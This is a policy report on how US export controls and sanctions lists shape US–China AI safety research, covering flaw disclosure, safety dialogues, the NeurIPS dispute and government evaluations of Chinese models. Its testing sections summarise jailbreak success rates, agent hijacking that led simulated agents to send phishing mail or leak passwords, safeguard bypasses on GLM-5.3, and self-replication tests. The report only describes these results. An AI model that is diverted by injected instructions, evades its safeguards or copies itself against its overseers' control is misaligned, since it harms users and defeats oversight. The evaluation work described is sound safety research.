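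A developer that posts its weights on a public website has published them, so the listed laboratory may download them like anybody else. But if the developer sends the same file to that laboratory alone, for a joint safety study, it needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse. A university that plans to release its weights next month could argue that they already fall under the exclusion for fundamental research. BIS's guidance on that exclusion would give a lawyer little help, because it dates from 2016, long before weights became an export control issue.

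**A private warning about a flaw** is the hardest case. Suppose the researcher discovers that a certain string of text switches off the safeguards in the laboratory's open-weight model, and she wants to tell the laboratory before the public, as security researchers commonly do. Studying the model was lawful because its weights are public and came from China. But her report is new information from the United States, and its status under the rules depends on what she includes.

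A bare statement that the safeguards fail on some topic is probably not technology. The working string, with an explanation of why it works and how to retrain the model, would help the laboratory develop its software, so BIS could treat it as technology. The researcher would then need the fundamental-research exclusion. If she will publish everything in, say, 90 days, she has a decent argument, because she intends to publish and nobody has restricted her. But the delays that section 734.8 expressly accepts are mostly for checks on patents, sponsors' confidential information and government security, and they do not include time to repair a flaw.

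Her position is worse if she decides never to publish the working string because criminals could use it. Under the 2016 guidance, information that an investigator withholds from publication "because of security concerns" becomes subject to the EAR, and the laboratory needs that information to reproduce the problem. The rules make it legally safer to publish the attack to the whole world than to send it privately to the people best placed to fix the model. A private warning is less useful for an open-weight model than for one on a company's servers, since nobody can repair the copies already downloaded, but it could still protect the next version.

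The researcher can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, but the answer may come too late for a warning to be of much use. A more practical option is to describe the flaw in general terms and record in writing when she will publish the rest.

### Companies that are only on the Pentagon's list

The 1260H list does not ban exports to the organisations on it, which include Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, so none of the six cases needs a licence merely because the partner is listed. Other export rules still apply, including the checks on military end users and the control on advanced model weights, although the latter is not being enforced.

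The 1260H list's direct legal effects concern Pentagon spending. According to Tech Times, the ban on Pentagon contracts, in force since 30 June 2026, covers listed companies, their majority-owned subsidiaries and parent companies that hold a majority stake in them. The Entity List's equivalent ownership rule is suspended, so the 1260H list currently covers more affiliated companies.

The contract bans do not apply when an American professor co-writes a safety paper with Alibaba researchers, because she is not selling Alibaba's products to the Pentagon. This is true even if a civilian agency such as the National Science Foundation funds her work. But if a university supplies the Pentagon with a testing tool that contains one of Alibaba's models, the tool could fall under both the existing ban on listed companies' AI products and the ban on indirect purchases that starts in June 2027.

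Federal funding can also restrict research through the terms of the grant or contract, which may limit who takes part or who sees results before publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security reminds researchers that the export rules do not release them from controls they have accepted in those terms. Results from such an award count as fundamental research only if the researchers satisfy the controls and remain free to publish. Ignoring the controls would mainly put the funding at risk if the partner is only on the 1260H list, but if the partner is on the Entity List, an exchange that needed no licence could also come to require one.

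Tech Times reports that lawyers who follow the 1260H list treat a listing as an early warning of further restrictions, including an Entity List entry. If a partner is added to the Entity List during a project, the American side's earlier lawful transfers stay lawful, but later transfers of unpublished code may need a licence. A cautious team would therefore publish its shared code as it goes along.

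### Why institutions refuse lawful contact

Institutions can over-comply even when they read the law correctly. An institution that allows a borderline exchange bears the whole penalty if the exchange turns out to be prohibited, while the safety benefit goes to everyone who uses or is affected by the model.

Every figure in the following illustrative calculation is invented except the penalty. PolicyRisk gives about $377,700 per violation as the maximum civil penalty in 2026 under the emergency-powers law behind many American sanctions. The exact maximum under the export-control statute may differ. Suppose a university's lawyer sees a 2% chance that the private report about the flawed model will bring the maximum penalty. Suppose too that the report would prevent $1 million of expected harm worldwide, and that the university would receive a thousandth of that benefit.

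- Expected penalty for the university: 2% × $377,700 = $7,554
- Expected benefit for the university: $1,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = $1,000
- Expected benefit for everyone else: $999,000

The university refuses to send the report because it expects to lose $6,554 by doing so, even though the report is worth almost a million dollars to others. It would agree only if the lawyer put the chance of a penalty below about 0.26%, and few lawyers would give an estimate that low when the rules are as unclear as those on private warnings. For a project with 20 such transfers, the expected penalty rises to $151,080.

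BIS may well impose much less than the maximum, but even at a fifth of it, the expected penalty is about $1,500, which exceeds the university's $1,000. The calculation leaves out criminal penalties, which PolicyRisk gives as up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations. It also leaves out what the university gains in publications and reputation, which could be enough to justify a major project.

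Legal fees alone can deter a university from working with a listed organisation. If an hour or two of specialist advice costs $2,000, the university loses money even when the lawyer finds no risk. A rule clear enough that nobody needs to ask a lawyer therefore does more to prevent over-compliance than a favourable opinion in each case.

There is official evidence that uncertainty has this effect. In *Authorization of Certain Items to Entities on the Entity List*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledges that American companies limited their part in technical standards work because they did not know whether they needed licences. BIS responded with an exclusion for standards work. The burden of sorting people can have a similar result. The June 2026 order concerned foreign nationals, but Anthropic switched off the two models for all its customers, including Americans, rather than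 try to separate them by nationality.

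## Joint safety research with listed laboratories

The US Commerce Department listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence about a year and a half after the academy's leaders began signing joint statements with Western safety researchers. Those researchers could still publish with the academy, meet its staff at open events and download its models after the listing, but it is only partly clear how much they still do. Some of the best-documented damage from American lists has been to Chinese scientists whose institutions are not listed.

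### The Beijing academy

The academy was founded in 2018. Chen reports in *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation* that the academy has, by its own count, released around 200 open AI models, with nearly 600 million downloads. Its leaders were early participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where scientists from China and the West agree on public statements about the dangers of advanced AI.

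The website *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists Zhang Hongjiang, the academy's founding chairman, as a signatory at the series' first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023. He signed again in Beijing in March 2024, along with the academy's chairman, Huang Tiejun, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan. The Beijing statement called for a ban on developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, deceive their creators or help people build weapons of mass destruction. Zhang and Wang also signed the Venice statement in September 2024.

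The academy does technical safety work too. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) lists it among the Chinese bodies that have done substantial work on testing models. These bodies test for problems ranging from outputs that embarrass the Chinese state to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the paper finds the quality of the tests sometimes unclear.

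In March 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security listed the academy together with Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, a company with an office on the same floor. It gave one reason for both, citing advanced computing chips for defence purposes alongside the AI models, so readers cannot tell whether the academy, the company or both worked on the chips. The bureau did not name a model, contract or military customer in the rule.

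The academy's entry covers every item subject to the EAR and some foreign-made items produced with American technology, so a European supplier cannot assume it is exempt. The presumption of denial is slightly milder than the flat "policy of denial" the bureau applied to Inspur's subsidiaries in the same rule.

The academy called its listing a "mistake" and demanded that Washington revoke it. According to Chen, it told reporters that the decision had "seriously undermined open cooperation in global AI". Cheng reported that the academy also cited its participation in international dialogues on AI safety.

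The complaint is only partly convincing, because Americans can still use the academy's published papers and open models. Publishing openly also does not disprove the American allegation, since a laboratory can publish 200 models and still do other work for the armed forces. But the academy needs chips and software to do research at all, and a foreign university that reads "for defense purposes" in an official notice may not check which exchanges remain lawful.

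There is little evidence of what the academy's foreign partners did next. Singer and colleagues still described the academy as part of China's AI safety association in June 2025, but the other members are Chinese institutions, which had little reason to expel it. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* lists Bu Yuyan of the academy as a contributor, along with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The contributor list includes people who only commented on the text, and it does not establish whether Bu contributed before or after the academy was listed. Neither source describes a foreign partner publicly breaking with the academy or starting a new technical project with it.

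### Who stayed in the dialogues

The safety dialogues are Track II dialogues, in which experts from rival countries talk without officially representing their governments. They continued after the academy's listing. The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, hosted the fourth meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Participants warned in a statement that some AI systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' control. They then presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives.

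It is unclear whether anyone from the academy signed in Shanghai. The series' website marks only the former diplomat Fu Ying as a Shanghai signatory, though it lists Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell among those who attended. The markings are evidently incomplete, so the academy's leaders may have signed even though the website doesn't mark them.

The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, leaves the same doubt. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) names the four founders of the series, Yao, Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhang Ya-Qin is a former president of Baidu, but he moved to Tsinghua long before the Pentagon listed it. The London declaration warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

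There is better evidence about Zhipu, which the Commerce Department put on the Entity List in January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had signed the Beijing statement, and its chief scientist, Tang Jie, had signed the Venice statement. Tang later signed a public appeal for international limits on AI. Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists him among the initial signatories, with the heads of several Western safety organisations.

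Tang could have signed only as a Tsinghua professor, but he signed as the founder of Z.ai, Zhipu's newer name. So at least one senior figure from a listed company stayed in public safety work without hiding the connection, and the Western signatories accepted his name next to theirs. Dual posts are common in this group. Huang Tiejun of the Beijing academy, for example, is also a professor at Peking University. Scientists with two posts can keep attending meetings on behalf of their unlisted institution, so participant lists are a poor measure of how far a listed laboratory has withdrawn.

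Tsinghua is also the Chinese partner in the longest-running dialogue. Its Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, began talks on AI and national security in October 2019. They had held twelve rounds, according to Yaqi Li's essay *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Two private foundations fund the talks. In August 2024, the two sides published a glossary that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side, and updated it in January 2026.

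The academy's listing did not restrict Tsinghua, although MERICS says Tsinghua does important military AI research and trains PLA students in computer science. Dialogue organisers who choose a university over a listed laboratory may therefore reduce their legal risk while working with a partner whose ties to the Chinese military are just as close.

China's AI safety association raises the opposite problem, because some of its members do have listings or official ties that can lead to one. It began in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris AI summit, a month before the Beijing academy was listed, and presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues describe it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government, and they found few signs that it would test models itself. Besides the Beijing academy and Tsinghua,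 its members include research bodies under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which the Pentagon cites in its entries on Alibaba and Baidu. One of them, the China Center for Information Industry Development, offers services to the military industry and helps turn joint military and civilian innovations into products.

The academy is a member of the association, so an American institute that sends the association unpublished test code has to know which members will receive it. The association's flexible structure helps Beijing avoid choosing a single national champion, but it also makes the recipients hard to identify.

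In their summary, Singer and colleagues expect trouble between the association and Washington because the American institute's future is uncertain, the Trump administration emphasizes AI's opportunities over its safety, and attitudes in both countries are hawkish. They do not single out the Entity List, which suggests the association would have struggled to find an American partner even if the academy had stayed off the list.

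### Joint statements and joint experiments

Most of the channels that survived produce text.

| Channel | What it produces | People from listed bodies |
|---|---|---|
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Joint statements | Leaders of the academy and Zhipu signed before their listings; unclear since |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | A glossary | Unclear |
| Singapore Consensus | Research priorities | Chinese researchers signed; their employers are unclear |
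| China's AI safety association | Representation abroad and advice to the government | The academy is a member |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines | A public appeal | Zhipu's Tang signed after its listing |

The Singapore Consensus came out of a conference that Singapore's government hosted in April 2025, the month after the academy's listing. According to China Focus, 88 people from 11 countries signed it, including Chinese researchers. It lists the problems in AI safety that most need work. Agreeing on such a list can keep two countries from duplicating each other's work or neglecting the same problem, but it does not commit the signatories to work together on those problems.

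The essay also mentions joint research on whether AI safety is a global public good, conducted by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise registered in Beijing. This is closer to research in the ordinary sense, though it concerns policy.

A scientist can sign a statement on her own authority, and the finished statement is public. A joint experiment requires far more from the partners. To study whether a model deceives its testers, for instance, they would have to agree on the tests, run them, exchange records of the model's behaviour and correct one another's code for months before publishing. Even where the export rules permit this work, a university administrator has to approve it and a funder has to pay for it, and either can refuse because of the listing.

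A listing should therefore hurt joint experiments much more than joint statements, so the fact that the statements have continued is weak evidence that the experiments have. Bucknall and colleagues cite figures showing that Americans and Chinese write technical safety papers together, but those figures count papers by country, so they do not show how many involve the academy, Zhipu or any other listed laboratory.

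### Has cooperation intensified?

Li makes the boldest claim about the surviving collaborations, in an essay that was a runner-up in a China Focus contest. He writes that cooperation on AI governance research between the two countries "did not collapse; it intensified" under the second Trump administration, though he agrees that cooperation on policy has broken down.

His explanation of why the research channels lasted is plausible. Private foundations pay for them, so no government can end them by cutting a budget. Climate cooperation, by contrast, depended on leaders in both capitals and shrank when the US government lost interest. No established international body assesses AI risks as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses global warming, so the work is left to networks of researchers, many of whom have known one another for years.

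Some recent activity supports his view. In March 2026, American and Chinese researchers compared rules for advanced AI at Fudan University in Shanghai. On 30 April, Senator Bernie Sanders chaired a meeting on Capitol Hill where two Chinese scholars, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal in warning of existential risks from AI, according to I-AIIG (2026), a governance institute at Tsinghua. The Liu Chao Lab in Beijing reported that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also launched a research network on AI development and governance, although it links China and Britain.

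But these examples are also meetings, and the essay never compares the amount of joint research before and after January 2025. The Brookings–Tsinghua talks had already been running for five years by then. The safety dialogues have become less frequent. The first three meetings were about four and six months apart, while the fourth and fifth each came about ten months after the one before. The organisers may have had good reasons for the slower pace, but it does not indicate intensification.

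Researchers outside the dialogues describe a decline. Ren Mengye, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that he has seen "very few, if any, collaborations" between the two countries (*The AI Science Separation*, 2026). He added that colleagues worry about whether they should even give a talk at a Chinese university. A professor at a leading American public university said he is very careful about contact with colleagues in China, even though all his research is public. His department now struggles to find any applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University.

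Both accounts can be true, because a few dozen well-known scientists with foundation money can keep meeting while thousands of less prominent ones no longer start projects together. Li concedes that the dialogue participants have little contact with the people who advise Congress on AI. He also reports that Western researchers cannot always tell whether a Chinese co-author is giving an independent view or the government's, a trust problem unrelated to American lists.

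### What the paper counts can establish

The broadest figures come from Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications over 25 years from the Web of Science, a database of scientific papers. According to The Wire China, she found that AI collaboration between China and the United States peaked in 2019 and that joint papers have made up a shrinking share of the total in recent years. Research networks are forming two clusters, one around each country.

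The decline after the peak is hard to attribute to the listings of SenseTime, Megvii and others in October of that year, because several other things happened around the same time. The first Trump administration was running the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that mostly targeted scholars of Chinese heritage. Visas became harder to get, and the pandemic soon stopped most travel. The listings of Zhipu and the Beijing academy cannot have caused the decline, because they came more than five years after the peak.

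A falling share of joint papers does not always mean less cooperation. Suppose researchers in two countries write 10,000 papers together out of 100,000 in one year, and 10,000 out of 200,000 a few years later. The joint share has halved, from 10% to 5%, although the number of joint papers is the same. Chinese output has grown very fast. Authors based in China led 40% of the articles that the Association for Computing Machinery published in 2025, double the share in 2020.

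In Europe, by contrast, AI research collaboration with China kept growing through the 2019 listings. European and Chinese researchers wrote more than twice as many AI papers together in 2021 as in 2017, according to MERICS. Joint papers rose from about 5% to about 10% of Europe's total, but only from 6% to 8% of China's, because Chinese output was growing so quickly. European universities have less to fear from American export law than American universities do, which may explain part of the difference. MERICS described the collaboration but did not estimate how the listings affected it.

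These studies also do not isolate safety research. Their totals cover all of AI, including large fields such as computer vision, so joint safety work could disappear without visibly changing them. The same is true of another figure that MERICS cites, the 64,325 papers that Chinese and American researchers wrote together between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times the British–American total. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) states its finding in its title, which refers to AI research in general. If the finding also holds for safety research, the loss from ended partnerships is greater than the number of missing papers suggests.

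To measure the effect of a listing, a researcher would need to compare listed laboratories with similar unlisted ones, before and after. Suppose the Beijing academy's joint safety papers with Americans fell from 20 a year to 10, while those of comparable unlisted laboratories fell from 20 to 16. The general chill would account for a drop of 4, and the listing for the other 6:

(20 − 10) − (20 − 16) = 6

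These numbers are invented too, and real ones would be hard to interpret. A single institute writes few safety papers with Americans in any year, so a drop of that size could be due to chance. Papers published in 2025 may also report work that began before the listing. There is currently not enough evidence to estimate the effect on safety research.

### The NeurIPS dispute

In March 2026, a mistake by the organiser of NeurIPS, one of the world's leading AI conferences, set off a boycott within days. The conference belongs to an American foundation, but in 2025 China overtook the United States in papers presented there, and Tsinghua replaced Google as the largest contributor. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was a top-tier sponsor that year, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

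On 23 March NeurIPS published a handbook that excluded papers from institutions under American sanctions. The handbook linked to a search tool run by OFAC, the Treasury's sanctions office. The tool covers many more organisations than the conference had to exclude, and the handbook appeared to shut out companies including Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk.

The link led to a search tool that covers lists with very different consequences. American law forbids providing services, including peer review and publishing, to "Specially Designated Nationals", people and organisations whose assets the Treasury has frozen. The tool also covers the Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies. That list bans only buying the companies' shares, but NeurIPS had in effect banned publishing their papers too. The tool does not cover the Entity List, so being on that list would not by itself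 have excluded the Beijing academy.

Chinese organisations responded quickly. On 25 March the China Computer Federation, a professional society, urged Chinese computer scientists not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. It threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues, according to *中国科协、中国计算机学会发布声明* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news site Huanqiu. Two days later the China Association for Science and Technology's *Statement* (2026) ended travel funding for the conference. The association also stopped recognising NeurIPS 2026 papers as representative achievements in applications for its projects, though it let Chinese societies assess the papers' merit separately.

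Researchers elsewhere also objected. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore with no tie to a listed institution, refused to review for NeurIPS that year, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026).

NeurIPS reversed the rule on 27 March, soon after the science association's announcement, according to Baptista's reporting for Reuters. The organisers blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers. "The responsibility for that error is ours as an organization," NeurIPS (2026) wrote. They said they had not intended to go beyond what the law required.

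The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, excludes only Specially Designated Nationals and anyone who represents or is affiliated with one. The rule still matters in China, which has about 873 entities on the list, according to Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. The NeurIPS page also places OFAC, which keeps the lists, in the State Department, although it is part of the Treasury. Since a major conference with its own lawyers made this mistake and confused the lists, a small safety workshop is unlikely to do better.

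Correcting the rule took four days, but in April the Chinese science association was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers, The Wire China reported. A Chinese scientist who had helped run the conference's reviews said that many colleagues would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would look "politically incorrect" and hurt their careers. This pressure came from the Chinese side and affected researchers whether or not the United States had listed their employers.

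Not everyone in China withdrew, and the organising committee for 2026 includes people from Peking University and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The main conference opens in Sydney on 6 December. The science association and other national bodies have been asking organisers of Chinese AI conferences how their events could compete with foreign ones. If those events become competitive, Chinese safety researchers will have less reason to present their work where American researchers can question it.

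## Testing each other's models

A listing does little to stop Americans from testing a Chinese model, but it makes joint testing with the model's maker much harder. In July 2026 a US government centre published a 21-page assessment of a model from Zhipu, which had been on the Entity List for a year and a half. The testers downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on their own servers.

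### The steps of a shared evaluation

Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory want to jointly test whether a new model could help someone break into a computer network. They would have to agree on the threat, choose the test items, get access to the model, compare their results and report anything dangerous to someone who can act on it.

Partners need to take some care in agreeing on which threat they are testing for. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, gave Zhipu's GLM-5.2 thirty cyber requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them. But according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's code. These results would be fairly reassuring to a partner who worries about beginners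 asking for help in plain words, but not to one who worries about skilled criminals.

Partners can easily share public test items. Secret ones stay out of a model's training data, but outsiders then have to take the results on trust.

Test results are hard to compare because the same model can score differently from one test to another. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 in mathematics were 5–10% lower when the testers left out a prompt that Zhipu recommends. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 browser-hacking tasks, the model scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report and 24% in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which CAISI published the same month with Britain's AI Security Institute. Two rival governments might well argue about a gap that allies can accept.

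Testers usually report a flaw in one model to its maker, but they may have to report a flaw that threatens several countries to those countries' governments. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposed US–China notification system for AI incidents, which might provide an official route for such reports.

An Entity List entry that covers every item subject to the EAR affects these steps very unevenly.

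| Step | Effect of the listing | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the threat | Leaves open discussion alone; discourages closed meetings | Unpublished technical details could come up |
| Choose test items | Leaves public items alone; blocks most secret ones | Unpublished American test software generally needs a licence |
| Get access to the model | Leaves downloads of Chinese models alone; blocks transfers of unreleased American weights | The list restricts what goes to the listed organisation |
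| Compare results | Leaves published scores alone; discourages the exchange of unpublished methods and records | Partners may struggle to separate a result from controlled technology |
| Report dangerous findings | Discourages private warnings | Their legal status is unclear |

A 1260H listing blocks none of these steps by itself.

### The American government's tests

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan instructed CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. CAISI has tested models from companies on the lists and from companies that are not.

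| Date | Model | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
| November 2025 | Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the American frontier |
| July 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release |
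| July 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3, tested jointly with Britain | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks |
| September 2026 | Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | The most cyber-capable open-weight model so far |

The 2025 test compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. The testers also evaluated agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from a user's task. In the simulation, some of the diverted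 agents sent phishing emails or gave away passwords.

For V4 Pro, CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and chose them before it saw the results. To combine the scores, it borrowed a method from school examinations, which treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then converts abilities to a points scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. This 460-point lead means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time.

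CAISI (2026) measured DeepSeek V4's lag behind American models by matching it to GPT-5, which performed about as well and was released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind. DeepSeek may have chosen tests that suited its model, or the model may have seen some public questions in training. Secret tests help guard against both.

But a single ability score doesn't show how much the gap between models varies by task. DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5 both solved 96% of the problems from an advanced school mathematics contest, but on difficult hacking challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek V4 an estimated 32%. The delay also depends on the tasks chosen. In cyber tests, UK AISI found DeepSeek V4 comparable to an American model released five months earlier, and GLM-5.2 comparable to models released four months earlier. The open-weight models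 it tested in 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

The Kimi K3 evaluation included a simulated attack on a corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly protected systems once somebody had given it a way in.

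### Are the tests fair?

The politics around CAISI's first DeepSeek report made it easy to criticize. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted." A personal essay, *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, objects that the report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or stolen data. The objection is fair, but CAISI did find a real weakness in how easily other people can misuse or hijack the models, though this is not evidence of bad intent by DeepSeek.

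Some comparisons are also uneven in ways that matter more than the language. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the American models with the extra filters that their makers add to their public services. It ran GLM-5.2 without additional filters, as somebody who downloads the weights would. The comparison is sensible for a customer choosing between those American services and the downloaded model, but it is a poor guide to the safety of Zhipu's own hosted service. CAISI acknowledges that tests of that service might give different results.

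*China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on the hacking benchmark, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The benchmark is public, but Moonshot cannot repeat the comparison because the agencies did not name the American models.

On the whole, though, the 2026 reports look like serious measurement. CAISI checked its set-up by reproducing some of the developers' own scores, and it published results that favour Chinese companies. DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 withstood every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. A politically sponsored test can still be accurate, but the sponsorship gives a Chinese company less reason to help with the next test.

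### What the maker could add

CAISI's comparisons of American and Chinese models in effect had cooperation from only the American side. To measure what the strongest American models can do, CAISI tested versions with some of their safeguards switched off. The public cannot get these versions, so the American developers must have cooperated. For the Chinese models, CAISI used versions that anyone could download.

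CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's help, so it had to guess at things the company's engineers could easily have told it. For example, the model exists in a full version and a compressed one, and CAISI chose the compressed one because it "seems to be" what Zhipu serves to its users, which CAISI inferred from a third-party website. A developer can also give testers access before release, when it can still fix a dangerous model or hold it back.

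Testing a model without its maker's involvement is more independent, because the company cannot choose the questions or delay the results. It works best with open weights. CAISI and its British counterpart tested Kimi K3 before its weights were due out, and they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. The agencies do not explain why hosting was a problem, but one possible reason is that sending secret questions to a model on another organisation's servers may reveal them to the operator.

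Chinese researchers test American models in the same way when they can. In *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), a group at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether models could create working copies of themselves on a computer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 90%. Both are open-weight models, so the group needed no help from either company. But the most capable American models are closed, so Chinese researchers can study one only if its maker accepts them as customers.

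Removing the listings would not by itself produce joint tests. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models again in 2026. The two companies did not reach an agreement even though both are American, neither is on any of these lists, and they had tested each other's models the year before.

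### Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

The UK government announced that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer of frontier models among them. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they were uninterested.

Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework. According to the law firm Freshfields, the framework had to set thresholds above which the company would consider a risk intolerable. If the company could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The thresholds were due before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

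The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January, about a month before that deadline. Nothing in the official reason suggests that the Seoul pledge affected the decision. But other Chinese developers could see that the pledge had not protected Zhipu, the only Chinese company to sign it. They had a domestic alternative, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which Zhipu signed along with Alibaba and Baidu.

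It is unclear whether Zhipu published the thresholds it promised in Seoul. The listing did not stop it from doing so, because a Chinese company needs no American licence to post a document on its own website. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can judge whether a later release broke the promise.

Z.ai's clearest safety decision since then came in August 2026. It had trained GLM-5.3 to be unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and it announced that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls (Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026)). During the delay it worked with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, said that to the best of their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified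 a delayed open release on safety grounds before (*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

The controls turned out to be weak. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that testers at Anthropic got past them between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has an interest in that result. But CAISI had already warned about GLM-5.2 that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards when they run it on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars of computing.

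Joint testing could have helped during the two-week delay, because Zhipu had not yet released the weights. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about five weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic published its own on 29 September. An American laboratory that found the weaknesses in August would have had to work out whether it could legally send Zhipu the details. Both American assessments treat Zhipu as a subject of study, and CAISI's long report on GLM-5.2 describes no exchange with the company. The House report has an annex headed "Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force", which is likely to discourage officials in Washington from starting one.

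### A testing network without China

Governments can test models together through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States founded it in November 2024, according to UK AISI. In the network's first joint exercise that month, American, British and Singaporean testers evaluated Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents.

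In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator. The British Department for Science, Innovation & Technology said that the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. MLex reported it under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025). The network's practical work has continued to focus on testing. Its members met again in Seoul and issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives advice on matters such as setting objectives and selecting tests.

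The listings do not explain China's absence well. The network started two months before the United States listed Zhipu and four months before it listed the Beijing academy. The network's members are governments and the European Union, and none of the American lists bars officials from meeting Chinese officials. China also had no obvious institute to represent it at the time, since its AI safety association began only in February 2025.

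Political rivalry better explains China's absence from the network. CAISI says its aims there include work to "counter authoritarian influence", and it is hard to see how China could join a group in which the leading AI power pursues that aim. It is unclear whether China ever asked to join.

If China's association joined later, the listing of one of its members, the Beijing academy, would still complicate any sharing of unpublished American test software.

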